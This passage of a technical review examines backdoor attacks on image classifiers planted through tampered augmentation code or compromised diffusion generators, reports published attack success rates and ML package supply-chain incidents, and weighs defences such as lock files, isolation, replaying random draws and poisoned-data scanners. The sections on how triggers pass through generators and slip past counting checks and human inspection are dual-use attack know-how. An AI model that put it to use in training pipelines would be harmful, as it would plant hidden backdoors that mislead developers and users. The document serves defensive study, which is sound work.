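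Diffusion models can reproduce a poisoning trigger because they copy regularities in their training data. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) reported that when models were trained on poisoned images, the trigger appeared in a larger share of the generated images than of the training images.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, traced the trigger one stage further, into a classifier. They assume the attacker publishes a compromised diffusion model and has no access to the victim's data or training program. The victim prompts the model with class names and mixes the resulting images with an equal number of real photographs. The model adds a trigger to images of only one class. These images still show the right object, so their labels are correct.

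The table shows results when the attacker had put the trigger on every image of that class in the generator's own training data. ImageNet-10 is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and generator | Accuracy, real images only | With a clean generator | With a compromised generator | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 93.8% | 94.5% | 94.2–94.4% | 63–99.6% |
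| ImageNet-10, trained from scratch | 82.4% | 86.2% | 84.4–85.6% | 52–67% |
| ImageNet-10, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | 82.4% | 86.5% | 84.8–85.2% | 47–64% |

The compromised images improved the classifier's accuracy by up to about 3 points, so a developer who compared results with and without them would have a good reason to keep using the generator. The backdoor lowered accuracy only relative to a clean version of the same generator, which the developer doesn't have. This removes the most obvious warning sign in the experiments of Rance and colleagues.

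The attack was less reliable than direct poisoning in most cases. The generator reproduced simple patterns well, and one worked slightly better than when Lu and colleagues added it directly to the classifier's training data. Triggers that depended on fine detail lost much of their effect, and the success rate of one fell from 98.8% to 63.3%. When the attacker had altered only half the images of the chosen class, success on CIFAR-10 dropped to between 14% and 76%. In that case, the generator learned from a mixture of clean and altered images and reproduced the trigger less consistently.

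Large pretrained generators were also hard to tamper with at first, and simply fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on altered images gave a success rate of 2.5%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to what the model had already learned, its internal compression of images, and the denoising process, which tends to smooth away fine patterns. They partly overcame these obstacles with a purpose-built training method. An attacker therefore needs some expertise, but much less computing power than training a large generator from scratch would take. The classifiers used a basic training recipe, so the results don't show how well the backdoor would survive strong augmentation such as CutMix.

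The attacker in *Data-Chain Backdoor* never sees the victim's photographs. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with more access, including control of the generation process and access to the original dataset. This setup fits a dishonest augmentation service better than a downloaded model. Across six small datasets, the attack succeeded 71.7% of the time on average and barely changed accuracy on clean images. Success ranged from 98.3% on a subset of CIFAR-10 to 39.9% on a dataset covering 196 car models. Xiang and colleagues think the large number of classes made the cars harder to attack.

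Twenty people who had been told what to look for tried to pick out the altered picture from sets of five. They chose the wrong picture 80.2% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from random guessing. Looking at generated images is therefore not a dependable check on this kind of tampering.

Older clean-label methods mostly did worse when Xiang and colleagues applied them to generated images. One method's average success fell from 22.7% on photographs to 7.9% on generated images. They explain that an untampered classifier remains more confident about the class of a generated image after the trigger is added, and that a network is less likely to learn the trigger during training if the object is still easy to recognise. The measurements only partly support this explanation. On pictures of pets, the classifier's confidence was almost the same for photographs (0.29) and generated images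 (0.30), yet the same method's success fell from 18.1% to 4.4%.

That method succeeded 75% of the time in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Lu and colleagues, but only 9% of the time on generated images in Xiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 subset. The attackers' positions explain some of the difference. Lu and colleagues altered all the images of one class before training the generator, and trained their classifier on the full dataset. Xiang and colleagues altered a much smaller share of the images, had only 100 photographs per class and tuned every method to keep the trigger invisible. Success rates from such different set-ups are a poor guide to how likely an attack would be to work on a particular project.

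Aiken and colleagues tested classifiers trained entirely on generated images, using CIFAR-10 and two sets of traffic signs. Under ordinary use, between 3% and 29% of the generated images of the chosen class contained the hidden mark, and almost none of the other images did. In the version that kept labels correct, the share was 9% to 13%. The generator's overall image quality hardly changed. They report high success rates in the classifiers, but they made the mark easy to detect so that software could count it. They say a real attacker could use a subtler mark, though the experiments with finely detailed triggers suggest it would also be less reliable.

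The evidence may not apply to every kind of generator. The 2026 review *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* notes that research on backdoors passed on through generated data has dealt mainly with diffusion models. Flow-based generators turn noise into an image along a continuous path, and it is still unclear whether this would make a trigger more or less likely to reach the classifier.

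## Whether the augmentation step is a special risk, and how it can be checked

One objection is that the danger is untrusted code in general, so augmentation deserves no special attention. Augmentation code usually runs with the same permissions as the rest of the training program, so someone who can tamper with it can often also read the developer's passwords, change the labels or overwrite the finished model. With that much access, planting a backdoor through random crops seems needlessly complicated. Rance and colleagues cite earlier, more direct attacks that changed a model's parameters after training or built a malicious component into the network's design.

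The objection holds for a training program that gives all its code the same access. A developer can instead isolate the transforms so that they cannot reach the network, the password files or the model. This prevents theft and direct editing of the model, but the transforms can still influence the model through the altered images they return, because it trains on them. The developer cannot remove that influence without giving up augmentation.

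Isolation doesn't protect against a tampered image generator either, because the trigger is part of the generator's normal output. A reviewer also can't find the trigger by reading the generator's parameters.

The table compares what an attacker can do from four positions and what evidence remains afterwards.

| Attacker controls | What this allows | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Altering images or labels, usually a small share of them | The altered files, unless someone deletes or restores them |
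| Data order | Repeating, omitting and reordering stored images | Nothing in the dataset; a log of every batch would show the repeats and omissions |
| Augmentation | Altering any view, choosing among valid views and, in many programs, changing labels | Nothing in the dataset; the tampered code or generator, if someone kept that version, and any saved views |
| All training code | Everything above, plus editing the parameters or the network's design and stealing passwords | Tampered code, network traffic and logs, though the attacker may be able to delete the logs |

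An attacker who controls all the training code has the most power, but can leave more evidence to find later. For example, a malicious component in the network's design stays in every copy of the released model, whereas tampered transforms do not.

### What attackers have done with machine-learning packages

In December 2024, an attacker published four tampered releases of Ultralytics, a library that trains object detectors and augments their training images. The added code downloaded and ran cryptocurrency mining software when a user created one of the library's YOLO models, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the releases were available for more than 12 hours. The attacker could have used the same access to tamper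 with the augmentation code, but used it to make money from the victims' computers instead.

In a case from May 2025, ReversingLabs, a security company, extracted malicious code from a PyTorch model file. According to GCVE's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025), the code sent out the user's name, IP address and settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Anyone who downloads a generator faces the same danger, because some model formats can run code as soon as a program loads the file. A scanner can search the file for such code, but it would not find a backdoor that the model had learned, because that exists only as parameter values.

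The attacks of 2026 were mostly attempts to steal credentials, such as passwords and access keys:

- In March, an attacker released malicious versions of LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in about two and a half hours. PyPI is the main public index of Python packages.
- In April, three malicious releases of Xinference, which runs models on a user's own servers, followed the same pattern, according to *A Poisoned Xinference Package Targets AI Inference Servers* (2026).
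- Also in April, two releases of PyTorch Lightning contained code that appeared to collect credentials, according to its developers' advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026).
- In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) describe credential theft and the loading of further code in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*.
- In November, two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents contained a credential stealer, as reported in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026).

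PyTorch Lightning is the closest of these to augmentation, because it runs the training loop and handles images, labels and parameters. But an attacker doesn't need to compromise a training library. In the October and November attacks, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the affected package. Such code could replace another library's transform while a training program was running. This supports the objection that augmentation is only one of many ways to attack training.

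In the nearest case to deliberate interference with training, TikTok's parent company sued a former intern for allegedly sabotaging model training by manipulating code (Reuters, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, 2024). The company claims that he tampered with a research project in June and July 2024 but did not affect official projects, according to TechNode (2024). The alleged sabotage did not involve a planted backdoor, and a search found no verdict.

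A web search also found no real case of a backdoor planted through augmentation. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a successful attack would leave little trace. But most attackers have better uses for the same access. After the October attack on LiteLLM, the thieves began testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A backdoor, by contrast, is useful only if the victim deploys the model and the attacker can show it the trigger.

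A compromised package is therefore much more likely to steal an ordinary image-classification project's credentials than to plant a backdoor in its model. A backdoor is more plausible if the model protects something valuable, such as a building with face recognition at the door. It might also go unnoticed for longer, because a tampered transform can plant a backdoor without reading private files or contacting an outside server. Credential stealers have to do both, and security companies look for this behaviour.

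### Pinning and reviewing the code

A developer can pin a project's packages by listing their exact versions in a lock file. A secure lock file also includes a hash of each package file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned and took the latest version. The estimate compares about 780 malicious downloads a minute with a usual rate of about 1,700, so it assumes that the usual rate continued during the attack.

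Developers can also tell the installer to ignore releases less than, say, three days old. This would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI blocked within hours. However, waiting can delay urgent security fixes, and it only helps if somebody else discovers the problem within those three days. A subtle change to a transform might go unnoticed for longer, given that the crops in PyTorch and TensorFlow differed for years. Once a tampered version is in the lock file, the installer will keep accepting it.

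Reviewers need to read the installed files as well as the public source code, because the mining software in Ultralytics was in the packages on PyPI but not in the GitHub repository. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first tampered with stored files used to build the package and later published more releases with an old access token. The later releases lacked attestations, signed records of how a package was built and published. Requiring attestations would have stopped those releases but not the first ones, which came through the project's normal publishing process.

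Approval by a second person can fail too. In October, the attacker used one LiteLLM engineer's account to start the release, another's to approve it and a third's to delete the records.

Careful reading of the augmentation code should expose two of the three attacks by Rance and colleagues, because flipping an image does not require changing its label and ordinary AugMix does not require training a second network. The main drawback is that someone has to review the code at every update. A project that needs only crops and flips can limit this work by writing its own short version of them, which will rarely have to change.

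### Restricting what a transform can reach

The three attacks needed different kinds of access. The first had to change labels. The AugMix version had to read labels, save information between calls and train a substitute network. Once trained, the generator needed only the images.

A training program can block most of this access by sending each transform only an image and its random settings, receiving an image back, and attaching the original label itself. It can also clear the transform's memory between calls and stop any call that takes too long. The AugMix attack ran 200 optimisation steps for each batch, far more work than ordinary AugMix does. These restrictions would block the label-changing and AugMix attacks in the form that Rance and colleagues tested. Mixup and CutMix need labels, so the developer should run them separately in short, reviewed code.

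Isolation takes engineering work, and copying images between separate processes can slow training. Starting a new process for every image would be safest but probably too slow for a large run. Restarting the process at intervals is faster but lets a transform save information until the next restart.

Blocking network access is worthwhile even though it does not protect against a backdoor. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted by Help Net Security, recommends blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones, deleting build environments after each job and using credentials that expire within an hour. Malware that steals credentials would then have few useful ones to take and no way to send them to the attacker.

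A transform that receives only an image can still add a trigger to one class if it can recognise that class. Recognising the class would require some kind of classifier, which would look out of place in the code for a flip. In a generator, the same ability would be hidden among the parameters.

### Counting and replaying the random draws

If a transform should happen at random, a developer can count how often it happens. In 10,000 flips with a probability of 0.5, the expected number is 5,000 and the standard deviation is

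$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.5\times0.5}=50.$$

A rate of 52% means 5,200 flips, four standard deviations above the expected 5,000. Correct code would produce a deviation at least that large, in either direction, about once in 16,000 tests.

This check takes almost no compute, but a brief change may not show up in a total. The AugMix attack used ten tampered batches. Suppose that tampered code mirrors every image in ten batches of 128, instead of the usual half, which adds about 640 flips. A CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs has 10 million views, so the total number of flips has a standard deviation of about 1,580. The extra flips move the total by only 0.4 standard deviations, which is within normal variation.

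Counting flips in each short stretch of training would expose this change, but not code that flips half the images in every batch and chooses which half to suit the attacker.

Replay can detect that choice because it checks each view separately. A trusted part of the program draws the random numbers, records them with the image's name, and passes them to the transform. Later, a reference implementation (a separate version of the transform that the developer has reviewed) applies the same draws to the stored image. If the draw called for no flip but the model received a mirrored image, a single comparison shows that something is wrong.

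The developer can replay a random sample of the views instead of all of them. If 640 of 10 million views are wrong, a 1% sample will include about six of the wrong ones on average, and the chance that it includes none is less than 0.2%. The program must keep the choice of sample hidden from the transform, because tampered code could otherwise produce correct output for the views that will be checked.

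Storing every view takes little space for small images but much more for large ones. The views from the CIFAR-10 run would take about 31 gigabytes uncompressed, while those from a 300-epoch ImageNet run at 224 × 224 pixels would take about 59 terabytes. Saving a 32-byte hash of each ImageNet view instead would take about 12 gigabytes, and the developer could then choose which views to replay after training.

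Hashes match only if the two versions produce exactly the same pixels. Different libraries may round colour values differently when they resize an image, so the developer needs either a reviewed copy of the same version or saved images to compare within a set tolerance. The tolerance must be small because some clean-label attacks change each colour value by only a few steps.

Replay will also miss an attack if the tampered code chooses its own random numbers and records them accurately, because the reference will reproduce the attacker's choices and its output will match. To detect attacks on batch selection, the trusted program should also record the order of the images. It should store the log where the training job cannot change it.

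For a generator, replay shows only that the same file produced the same picture. If the generator came with a backdoor, the replayed picture will contain the trigger too.

### Looking at the altered images

A program can compare every label before and after augmentation with little computation, but it usually takes a person to judge whether the picture still matches its label. If 1% of views contain an obvious trigger, a person who looks at 300 random views has a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger.

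People are much worse at noticing subtle changes. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 poisoning attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose pixels had changed but whose labels had not. Inspection is therefore useful against false labels and conspicuous marks, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that there are no hidden triggers. Inspection also cannot reveal an attack like the one on AugMix, in which every view is valid.

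Generated images are easier to check if the developer makes them before training and keeps the files. This takes storage space and limits the variety to the images already made, but investigators can examine the files if the model later behaves strangely.

### Comparison models and backdoor scans

A developer can train a second model with trusted transforms and compare it with the first. This can expose faults that lower accuracy, but it is a poor test for backdoors because the two models should make similar predictions on images without the trigger. For example, most of the label-changing backdoors on CIFAR-10 hardly affected clean accuracy.

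Repeating the run with trusted transforms and identical random draws is a stricter test. If training is fully reproducible, the two models should have exactly the same parameters, and any difference would need explaining. But training on GPUs often isn't that reproducible, and a developer who has already completed a full run with trusted transforms could simply use that model.

Backdoor scans look for signs of a trigger in the model or its inputs. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign any image to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may contain a backdoor. The method is better at detecting small patches than triggers that change the whole image, such as the rotations and blurs that Rance and colleagues used.

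Many such methods also need images known to be clean. According to Han and colleagues, Neural Cleanse assumes 1,000 are available, and a detector that examines image frequencies assumes 100. A single poisoned image among those 100 made the frequency detector perform worse than random guessing. This is less of a problem when an attacker has tampered only with augmentation, because the stored images are still clean.

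### Cleaning the data

Han and colleagues designed *SAGE* to find poisoned images in a dataset using very few verified examples. On CIFAR-10, these are two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons, 22 in total.

*SAGE* first trains a network on CIFAR-100 to place similar images close together. It then compares each unverified image with the 22 examples and estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

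$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and example $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples count. *SAGE* removes the image if its score is at least 0.5. With $\tau=13$, roughly the value that training produced in one set of tests, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean examples scores 0.95, so *SAGE* removes it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.6, it would score 0.27 and *SAGE* would keep it.

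Han and colleagues tested *SAGE* on three attacks that aim to make a model misclassify one particular image. Each attack used 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. *SAGE* found at least 480 of them on average and reduced the attacks' success to 5% or less. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean.

Accuracy fell by about 5 points when the classifier was trained from scratch, but something in the training other than the removal of images could explain much of the loss. Another method removed only about 200 images and ended with nearly the same accuracy.

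*SAGE* was less effective against four clean-label backdoors. Trigger success fell from 90–94% to 13–46%, depending on the attack. One competing method reduced trigger success to about 10% or less, but its models classified only 46–55% of ordinary images correctly.

These tests all used poisoned images in a stored dataset. If the attacker tampers only with the augmentation code, the stored images are clean and *SAGE* has nothing to remove. The developer would have to save the augmented views and run *SAGE* on those. At the reported speed of four minutes for 50,000 images, checking 10 million views would take about 13 hours. Nobody has shown that *SAGE* can still separate poisoned images from clean ones after strong augmentation.

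*SAGE* suits generated images better if the developer has saved them before training. But somebody must first confirm two poisoned examples, and people often cannot tell poisoned images from clean ones. Han and colleagues also warn that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two confirmed examples would not lead to the rest. They have not tested *SAGE* against this. Removing individual images would not stop the AugMix attack, because the harm comes from the combination of views in a batch.
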